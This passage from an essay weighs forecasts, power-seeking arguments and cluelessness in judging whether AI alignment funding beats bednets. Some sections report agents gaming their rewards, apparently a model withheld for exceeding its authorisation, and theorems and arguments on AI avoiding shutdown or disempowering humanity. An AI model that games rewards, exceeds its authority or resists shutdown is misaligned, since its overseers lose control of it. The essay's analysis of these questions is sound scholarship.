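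- misuse of AI pushes average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale of how people rate their lives
- misaligned AI or an accident with AI does the same

The question about 2100 was far narrower. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems permanently ruled billions of people badly would not normally have counted.

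The participants also divided the thousand years into periods. These are the medians for at least one of the six outcomes:

| Group | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | None by 3023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 70% |
| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 60% |

The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, although their headline figure, which comes from the last column, is 30%. Medians need not add up, because a different person can be in the middle of each column. The sceptics' risk is more evenly spread than the concerned group's, as Rosenberg and colleagues say, but about half of it still falls before 2200.

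Broadening the question reduced the ratio between the two groups' medians but widened the gap in percentage points, while lengthening the period reduced both. For the period before 2100, the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' on the narrow question and less than five times on the broad one, but the gap grew from 20 to 27 percentage points. Extending the broad question to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3 and the gap to 10 points.

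The groups had always been closer on harms short of extinction. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that AI misuse would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, and the concerned group gave 2%. For an AI system intentionally causing extinction by then, the sceptics gave 0.02% and the concerned group 12%.

The time horizon matters because the sceptics expect much the same technology as the concerned group, but with slower consequences. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, and robots to lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4%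 in the concerned group.

This agreement is less useful for a thousand-year calculation than it looks, because three of the six outcomes could be temporary. The calculation requires the probability that a bad condition begins this century and persists for most of the next thousand years, and neither question covered that.

### The forecasters' record

The 2023 study grew out of a larger one, a tournament the Institute ran from June to October 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity. The specialists' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had an incentive to share their best arguments, but after four months neither group had persuaded the other much. The forecasts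 are now dated, because the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the results for 38 of 172 questions show that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to what actually happened:

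| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists are not necessarily also right about extinction. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the specialists by more. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate.

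Participants with better short-term records did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use those records to choose between 3% and 0.38%. Individual forecasters also did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

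Waiting for more results will be of limited help in judging these forecasts. If the concerned group's 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is spread evenly over the years, the chance between 2023 and 2030 is about 2%. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, a forecaster who said 20% by 2100 will have done almost exactly as well for that period as one who said 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, a system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such a system does arrive by 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates may be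 too late. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

An error of ten or fifteen years in the forecast arrival date of advanced AI hardly changes the number of years counted in a thousand-year sum. It matters much more for estimating how a grant for alignment research would affect the risk, because the research can only help if it is ready before the systems that need it.

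### Accuracy over decades

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who worked on both of the Institute's studies, has spent decades testing experts' predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. He and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that closed within a year or so.

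Some subjects remain predictable for longer than others. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) checked predictions from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but they had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster with time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

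The nuclear result is the more encouraging one for AI forecasting because it concerns a dangerous technology about which specialists knew something useful. But very few countries try to build a bomb, the work takes years, and there were past cases to learn from. AI has changed much faster, and there are no past AI takeovers to study. The longest period in the nuclear test was also only 25 years, a fortieth of the thousand-year horizon.

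### How wording changes the answers

The Institute also surveyed members of the public for the 2022 tournament. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one version of the survey and one in 15 million in another, a 750,000-fold difference.

This finding is real, but the two versions differed by more than a synonym. They also differed in whether people answered with a percentage or with odds of "one in" some number, and in the example probabilities people saw first. Either difference could matter a great deal. People who type a percentage tend to choose a whole number, so 1% may just mean "very unlikely". Reading the odds of several rare events first gives people a scale for comparing one in a thousand with one in a million. The second version may therefore have helped people express small probabilities, or it may have prompted them to give small ones. We can't tell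 from the survey which happened, because there is no true value to compare the answers with.

Specialists are probably harder to sway, since most of them had thought about the subject before, but they could still be influenced. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and a specialist with no firm view could easily have settled near that number. Selection may also have mattered, because 42% of the specialists had attended effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

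Even professional survey designers can mistake a predicted share for a probability. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected its report after readers found that it had misinterpreted one question. Panel members had predicted what share of the panel would later choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by 2030. A member who expects 30% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be nearly certain that the majority will choose something else.

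Definitions also vary between surveys. The panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* considered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, a threshold that many recoverable disasters would meet. A reader of the 2023 study asked whether AI would count as having "displaced humans" if people merely followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests. Participants who interpreted the phrase differently would have given different dates even if they expected the same future.

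### The power-seeking argument

Many of the higher estimates rely on an argument that advanced AI systems would seek power. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a well-known version with six steps, all of them about the world by 2070. In his 2021 report he assigned each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, at an affordable cost | 65% |
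| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the support for the steps about misalignment and power-seeking. Both steps draw on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. Thorstad grants that power helps with most goals, but argues that it doesn't follow that an agent will seek power, let alone seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. He gives the example that he could use more money but would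 not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Defenders of the argument point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it could not see them. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

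That exchange is weak evidence. A model can describe the right action in conversation and still do something else during a long task, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with harmful goals would have reason to hide them. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell short on staying within its authorisation, suggests that a model can understand an instruction and still not obey it. But Thorstad's main point is that the argument requires AI systems to try to take control of humanity, which is very different from exceeding an authorisation.

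He also examines a mathematical defence by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their simplest example, an agent can enter a small room, enter a larger room or shut down permanently. Each final state carries a reward, and the agent shuts down if shutdown has the highest one. But most arrangements of the same rewards put the highest one in a state the agent can reach only by staying switched on. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent does best under most reward functions by keeping its options open, and conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense.

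Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seizing power. He then imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more states than either room, so by the same counting argument most reward functions favour going there. A defender could answer that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will do by counting states, which undermines the original theorem too.

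His most persuasive objection is that training doesn't choose goals at random. A person who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. There are more harmful options than helpful ones, but the person wasn't just lucky to choose well, because upbringing doesn't instill values at random. Estimating how likely a dangerous goal is therefore requires evidence about which goals training produces, which a count of possible goals can't provide.

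If Thorstad is right, there is one less reason for high estimates, but he has not shown that the risk is low. How much an estimate should fall is again a matter of judgement. Halving Carlsmith's probabilities for the two disputed steps lowers his estimate from 5% to 1.3%. Cutting both to a tenth lowers it to 0.05%, half the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use for the coming century. At that risk, if $1 billion still prevented 1% of catastrophes, the AI grant would save a life for $2,000 over a thousand years, half the cost of saving one with bednets. Thorstad's challenge therefore weakens the large estimates in public debate more than the case for the grant, which started from a low estimate.

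### Should policy use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to support a probability and argue that none gives a reliable estimate for extinction by AI. An insurer counts past cases, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what future AI systems will do. The third way is personal judgement, and nobody can check how accurate it is for an event that happens at most once. Forecasters who are good at predicting elections have not shown that they can tell a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%.

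Narayanan and Kapoor add that governments owe the public reasons that people can examine. A law that restricts what companies may build does not meet that standard if it relies on a probability no one can justify. They prefer measures that would make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to name a probability still make a judgement about it. In the earlier example of a flawed AI system, release brings benefits worth 1 unit and a disaster does 500 units of harm, so release has a positive expected value only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.2%. A company that weighs harms against benefits and releases the system has treated the chance as lower than that, even if nobody wrote down an estimate. Writing one down at least lets other people object to it.

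This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the number is reliable. It does show that a decision-maker often needs to know only which side of a threshold the risk is on. Suppose one adviser puts the risk of the release at 0.1% and another at 20%, and they disagree about whether to go ahead. If a longer horizon raises the loss from the disaster to 5,000 units, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and both advisers oppose the release. Their dispute about the probability then no longer matters, but the decision depends on the assumed size of the loss, which is just as hard to check. Someone could also give a range instead of a single number.

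The forecasters' answers give some support to measures that don't depend on a precise estimate. Many sceptics in the 2023 study considered their own low figures worryingly high. In the 2022 tournament, specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the major risks. Agreeing on how to spend that sum doesn't show that they would agree to slow an industry down, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still largely applies to large and costly restrictions.

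### Correcting for noisy estimates

A funder who compares many projects and picks the one with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because picking the highest estimate tends to select a project whose random error raised its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three projects all have a true value of 0, and each estimate contains random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With ten projects, it will be 1.54.

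Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, rational bidders allow for this and adjust their bids. A funder can do the same by combining each estimate with a prior, a view of how good such projects usually are before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the noise both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the corrected value is

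m + (x − m) × s² / (s² + e²)

where *x* is the estimate, *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, and *e* is the standard deviation of the noise.

If a prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with a noise of 1 shrinks to 10 × 1/2 = 5. With a noise of 10, it shrinks to 10 × 1/101, or about 0.1. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, applied this reasoning to charity in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). If the noise grows along with the claim, a bigger claim deserves less weight. For example, an estimate of 100 with a noise of 100 shrinks to about 0.01.

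The shape of the prior matters as much as the noise. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of 10 is almost impossible, so a high estimate is much more likely to be a mistake. A heavy-tailed prior allows for rare projects that really are far better than the rest. A rough way to imitate one is to suppose that 99% of projects come from the original bell curve and 1% from another that is ten times as wide:

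| Estimate | Noise | Corrected value, bell curve | Corrected value, with 1% from the wider curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 50 |

With the heavier tail, a very high estimate is more likely to come from an outstanding project than from an enormous error, so it shrinks much less. But the tail does little to reduce the shrinkage of an estimate of 10 with a noise of 10, because ordinary projects often produce estimates like that.

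In Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of asteroids, pandemics and AI, the option with the weakest evidence has by far the highest estimate, which is the pattern the optimizer's curse would produce. AI safety may still be the best of the three. To see how much a correction could matter, suppose that a typical project does a tenth as much good per dollar as bednets, that projects commonly differ from this by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the AI estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If both spreads follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the formula applies to the logarithms. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the AI grant's estimate falls from 4,000 times as good as bednets to 0.3 times. With a thousand-year cut-off, it falls from four times to 0.14 times.

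Those corrected figures are medians, so the grant is probably worse than bednets. Its expected value is about 11 times the median, because a prior of this shape has a heavy tail when measured in lives saved. In expectation, the grant is therefore 3.1 times as good as bednets in the first case and 1.6 times as good in the second. But on the same assumptions, a project picked at random would be 1.4 times as good as bednets in expectation. Over a thousand years, nearly all of the AI grant's apparent advantage therefore comes from the assumed tail rather than from estimates about AI.

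## When the direction of the effect is unknown

The corrections for noise change how much good the $1 billion AI grant seems to do, but they all assume that the grant helps. It might instead make an AI catastrophe more likely, in which case every extra year in the sum adds to the harm. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" when someone has no adequate grounds for judging whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.

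### Effects that cancel out

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to judging acts by their consequences. Even trivial acts have enormous effects. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) gives the example of stopping to help an old woman across the road. Stopping delays her, and then other people, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to produce a different child. Everything that child goes on to do is then partly a result of stopping to help.

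Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a story about Johann Kühberger, who said that as a boy he had rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

Unforeseen good and bad effects almost certainly won't balance out over the centuries. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total tends to drift further from zero as effects accumulate, averaging about 8 units away after 100 effects and about 800 after a million. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old woman will turn out for the best.

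She still thinks we have good reason to help, because expected value depends on probabilities, not actual outcomes. For every story in which helping leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. If we give both stories the same probability, they don't affect the difference in expected value between helping and walking past, so only the foreseeable benefit to the old woman remains.

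Lenman rejects this step because it relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf. The chance that the book is red is a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow.

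Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some narrower version must be true. Medical researchers use similar reasoning when they start from a neutral view of whether a drug works, so anyone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Her answer is convincing in the case of the old woman, where each story about the consequences has an exact opposite.

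### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like this simple. In complex cases, we have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other.

Greaves's main example is bednets. Saving children may increase the population, or parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. A larger population may strain the environment or produce more inventions. She also mentions Emily Clough's worry that foreign funding for health services reduces the pressure on governments to provide their own. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't use the principle of indifference to cancel them out, and inconclusive arguments don't by themselves justify a probability of exactly 50%.

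Greaves and MacAskill deny that simple cluelessness threatens the case for AI safety spending. The spending is meant to make AI safer, and they think it would be too pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right, but the expected value could still be negative. A programme with a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 2 units of harm will probably help, but its expected value is −0.2 units.

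### Could alignment research do harm?

Alignment research looks like a complex case. If it works, AI systems are less likely to take control from people. But a system that follows instructions better is also a better product, so the research may attract investment and speed up the development of more powerful systems. A partial success may persuade a company to release a system it would otherwise have held back. Systems that reliably obey also give more power to whoever instructs them.

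Stephen Casper, a computer scientist about to join the Harvard Kennedy School, said in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He also supports a pause in AI development. He worries less about systems escaping control than about a few companies holding extremely powerful AI while the public becomes weaker. He doesn't object to all safety research, since his own technical work aims to make the safeguards on openly available models harder to remove.

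Casper puts the chance of doom at 5 to 10% and says this is enough to dominate the calculation as long as people can do something about it. He therefore agrees with many supporters of alignment research about how much is at stake, but disagrees with them about whether the research helps or harms.

Shapira, who also wants a pause, replies that persuading people that alignment teams are achieving too little is already hard enough without also arguing that they are harmful. This objection is about campaigning and doesn't show that Casper is wrong. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an online essay that isn't a reply to Casper, takes the opposite position. It proposes more than doubling the growth rate of the alignment field and, if possible, buying more time. It suggests that clear evidence that alignment is a problem the size of the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's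 money, would justify far more funding.

The difficulty of alignment affects whether extra research does more good than harm, as well as how much to spend on it. If the problem is easy, companies will probably solve it anyway for commercial reasons, and the effects of extra research will mostly be side effects. If it is very hard, extra research could remove more danger, provided that it gets far enough to work.

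The worry about concentrated power also depends on whether people would have used the dangerous system without the research. If a misaligned AI takeover and permanent rule by a human dictator would be equally bad, research that turns a takeover into human control does not make the outcome worse. The research does harm only where people would otherwise not have used the system at all.

Suppose that the outcome of 100 possible futures depends on the research and that half of those who gain control of such systems become dictators. In 60 of the futures, the research prevents a takeover, which produces 30 good futures. In the other 40, developers would have left the system switched off and all would have gone well, but the research persuades them to use it, which ruins 20, leaving a net gain of 10 good futures. If the split is 40 and 60 instead, the research produces 20 good futures and ruins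 30, a net loss of 10. The dispute is therefore largely about what developers would do without the research. People who expect them to go ahead regardless should favour the research, while people who think that a lack of control would stop them have a reason to side with Casper.

### An illustrative range

When the evidence doesn't support a single probability, some philosophers use a range, called an imprecise probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a $1 billion alignment programme changes the probability of a good future by somewhere between −0.001% and +0.002%, and the evidence doesn't favour any part of this range over another. With 10¹¹ lives at stake, as in the thousand-year sum, the programme is worth between −1 million and +2 million lives. The same money spent on bednets would save 250,000 lives, ignoring any long-run effects.

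| Rule | Programme or nothing? | Programme or bednets? |
|---|---|---|
| Use the midpoint of the range | Programme (+500,000 lives) | Programme |
| Choose the option with the best worst case | Nothing (0 against −1 million) | Bednets |
| Prefer an option only if it is better across the whole range | No preference | No preference |

The midpoint rule gives a definite answer, but it depends on where the range ends. If the lower end were −0.003%, the midpoint would be −500,000 lives, and anyone following the rule would reject the programme. Few people could say why −0.001% is a better lower end than −0.003%.

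The worst-case rule requires us to act as if the most pessimistic estimate for each option were correct. Mogensen doubts that so much pessimism is rationally required, though it may be permitted. The rule would also block almost any ambitious policy with a conceivable downside, including a pause in AI development.

The agreement rule in the last row avoids false precision but leaves the funder without guidance. The funder wouldn't need an exact estimate to get an answer, though. If new evidence raised the bottom of the range above +0.00025%, the programme would beat bednets on every remaining estimate.

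### What the agreement rule permits

The maximality rule, as Mogensen calls it, permits an act unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. He applies it to a choice between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant a seriously ill child's wish.

The bednets do far more direct good than the wishes. But Mogensen argues that long-run effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value, and that the evidence about them is so poor that a reasonable range will include some probabilities that favour the wishes. The rule then permits either donation. He admits that he can't prove the range must be that wide and relies on the reader's sense of how little we know.

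He expects a similar result for work on AI risk. There is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims, and none is likely soon, so he doubts that the maximality rule would oblige anyone to fund it. The rule still permits a donor to fund alignment work, but it also permits funding the granting of wishes instead.

Mogensen acknowledges that the rule has drawbacks. Suppose your probability that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 30% to 70%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and a second bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range, so the rule lets you decline the first and then the second.

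A stricter rule permits only acts that come out best on at least one probability in the range. If bednets do harm by increasing the population, then funding family planning may be better than funding a charity that grants wishes. Likewise, someone who thinks that alignment research backfires by speeding up AI development should look for ways to slow development down, and may have little reason to give the money to an unrelated cause. The rule narrows the choice only if these alternatives work. Mogensen points out that this is hard to establish for family planning, and it is no easier to establish for slowing AI.

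Mogensen doesn't claim that maximality is correct. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities but says he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Using a range of probabilities still requires us to list the possible outcomes. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that often we can't, a problem he calls unawareness. Some outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and we can describe others only vaguely. For example, "misaligned AI systems take over" covers an enormous variety of futures, some far worse than others.

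In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni replaces ordinary expected value with an "unawareness-inclusive" version. It gives an action a value for each plausible way of filling in the missing detail, rather than a single number. If neither of two actions has the higher value under every way of filling it in, he thinks we aren't justified in ranking the two actions.

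His 2026 summary, also called *Cluelessness*, divides the argument into three premises:

- To prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
- If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no such reason.
- Our understanding is that vague for every pair of actions.

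DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for everyone, everywhere and at all times, gives us no reason to prefer any action over another, but that people can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate.

Greaves and MacAskill address a similar challenge. A medieval thinker who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the value of science. We may be missing something just as important. They reply that a calculation can include a catch-all category for everything we haven't thought of. Learning what belongs in it might change our decision, but so might learning any other fact, and we can only act on what we know now.

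DiGiovanni answers that a gambler who doesn't know which number will come up still knows what the numbers are and what each one pays. Nobody can say what the catch-all contains, so any value we give it is arbitrary. Setting it to zero assumes that unknown benefits and harms balance exactly, and DiGiovanni sees no reason why they would still balance after we discover a new consideration, which should change our view of what else we might have missed. One commenter replies that if we know which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and carry on. DiGiovanni says that the information points in several directions at once, which is different from having no information.

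His third premise is the easiest to doubt, because it covers every pair of actions. People choose careers and governments set taxes without knowing all the consequences, and Greaves observes that we don't usually feel paralysed by such decisions. DiGiovanni replies that we can trust our judgement where we understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases, but with superintelligent AI we have neither that understanding nor that record.

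By that standard, cluelessness is a matter of degree and depends on the scale of the question. DiGiovanni's argument concerns total consequences across the cosmos, including civilisations spread over many stars. Counting only human lives on Earth until the year 3026 leaves out much of what he considers incomprehensible, but it still includes the arrival of superintelligent AI, which would affect nearly all of those years.

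### Acting on a best guess

Many critics think that a decision-maker should act on a single best estimate. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary, argues that probabilities should always be precise, and that complex cluelessness would otherwise affect choices about our own interests too. Others quoted in DiGiovanni's summary say that people who commit to precise numbers make better decisions in practice, and that forecasters' success on hard geopolitical questions suggests that our guesses about what does most good are also better than chance.

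DiGiovanni objects that nobody has tested guesses about the total consequences of an action. Forecasters' success at predicting events a year or so ahead offers some support for guesses about an action's early effects, such as whether a research programme will speed up the release of new models, but little for guesses about the year 3026. A best guess about alignment is therefore partly tested judgement about early effects and partly speculation about later ones, and any estimate of how much the early effects matter depends on that speculation.

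Another reply challenges the first premise. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, a 2026 competition entry on the same forum, observes that the premise concerns what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that we might be able to infer this indirectly. A patient who cannot list an operation's effects can still have good reason to expect that a surgeon would recommend it. It is hard to find an equivalent of the surgeon for alignment, because no one has a record of correctly judging effects over a thousand years.

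Greaves and MacAskill take no position on whether probabilities should be precise. They argue that using a range of probabilities wouldn't defeat their case, because no reasonable range would include the 0.001 lives per $100 that they reject as a single estimate, though they are less sure of this. Their reply works against someone who thinks the benefit may be very small. But 0.001 is still positive, and Casper worries that the true figure is negative. To answer him, they would need to show that a reasonable range excludes harm.

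### Ambiguity aversion

People often prefer known odds to unknown ones. Given one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on the first, whichever colour wins. This preference, called ambiguity aversion, seems to favour bednets, whose effects are well measured, over alignment research.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that this confuses being sure about the difference you make with being sure about how the world turns out. Suppose you will already receive $100 if a ball from the unknown urn is red. If someone offers you an extra $100 bet on black, you should place it on the same ball, because you will then win $100 whether it is red or black. The bet is ambiguous by itself, but it removes the ambiguity from your overall position. They think an altruist should care about the overall position.

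This distinction can reverse what the worst-case rule recommends. Suppose one view puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and implies that the alignment programme lowers it by 0.002 percentage points. Another view puts the risk at 1% and implies that the programme raises it by 0.001 percentage points. Someone who applies the rule to the difference the programme makes will reject it, because it might raise the risk, while someone who applies the rule to the state of the world will fund it, because it lowers the higher of the two risks from 20% to 19.998%.

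The result depends on the research helping most where the danger is greatest, which is plausible if the main danger is AI systems that nobody can control. But if the main danger is the people who control AI, research that strengthens them makes the worst case worse, and an ambiguity-averse altruist should oppose it.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider ambiguity aversion irrational, though they acknowledge that some philosophers defend it. Mogensen treats it as possibly rational. The maximality rule permits it, and he counts this in the rule's favour.

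### Keeping options open

A funder who can't tell whether a programme helps could save the money or pay for research into the question. In the illustrative example, suppose a $50 million study could reveal which end of the range is correct. With the remaining $950 million, the funder would save 1.9 million lives through the programme if it helps, or 237,500 lives through bednets if it does harm. Compared with buying bednets immediately, paying for the study saves 1.65 million more lives in the first case and 12,500 fewer in the second. The agreement rule still doesn't rank either option above the other, because the study is slightly worse at one end of the range. Most people would think this comparison is a good reason to pay for the study and counts against the rule.

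Money can also be saved for longer. Greaves and MacAskill report that Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out over 200 years, and that by 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. Even if an AI fund lasted as long, it would need trustees who could recognise a good project.

DiGiovanni thinks leaving decisions to the future has the same problem, because we can't weigh the effects of waiting either. Another commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* warns that a growing stock of resources may attract groups with military and political power. With AI, waiting can also remove options, since systems built in the meantime may settle matters that a later funder hoped to influence. Saving makes most sense when the missing evidence will arrive while funders can still act on it.

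### Does a shorter horizon help?

Shortening the horizon reduces the stakes, which can settle some comparisons. With a 100-year cut-off, 10¹⁰ lives are at stake and the illustrative programme is worth between −100,000 and +200,000 lives. Bednets save 250,000, so they do better on every estimate in the range. If the cut-off is beyond 125 years, the programme's best case is better than bednets, and the agreement rule no longer ranks the two.

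A thousand-year cut-off also protects the case for bednets from one kind of cluelessness. Bednets might slightly change the risk of human extinction as a side effect. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, an increase of about one in four billion billion would offset the 250,000 lives that $1 billion of nets saves, and nobody could rule out an increase that small. If only the next thousand years count, the increase would have to be one in 400,000. That is a quarter of the effect that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion spent deliberately on AI risk, and it would be a very surprising side effect of nets. Population effects are harder to dismiss, because the descendants of the children saved could live throughout the thousand years.

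In this example, the horizon doesn't affect whether the alignment programme is better than nothing. A shorter horizon brings both ends of the range closer to zero, but one stays negative and the other positive. The sign could change only if the research had different effects at different times, such as safer products this decade and a more secure dictatorship later. A horizon that ended before the later effect would make the research look good. Such a horizon is reasonable if there are grounds to think the dictatorship would soon collapse. But if evaluators care about the people living under it and leave them out only because their fate is hard to predict, the short horizon hides a possible harm.

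DiGiovanni discusses a more principled version of this move: setting aside the effects we are clueless about and acting on the rest. He thinks it would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits, but objects that the choice of which effects to group together is arbitrary. He also argues that focusing on lock-in within our lifetimes doesn't solve the problem, because we can't control our influence on such events precisely enough or compare their results in detail.

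Alignment research could speed up AI development, lead to premature releases and concentrate power within a few decades, so even a short horizon includes these effects. But near-term effects leave evidence. Within a few years, researchers could check whether methods published by safety teams mainly made new models more capable, and whether companies that adopted them released systems sooner. Researchers still wouldn't know what happens in 3026, but they could narrow the range of possible effects, which now runs from harm to benefit.

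## Tiny probabilities and enormous payoffs

Even if researchers could show that alignment work does more good than harm, one donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe might be minuscule. An expected-value calculation can still favour the donation, because a large enough payoff makes up for any probability above zero. Most people accept such a trade at odds of one in ten, but many balk at one in a trillion.

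### Pascal's mugging

In a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill an astronomical number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of victims is large enough, even a tiny chance that it is real outweighs the loss of five dollars.

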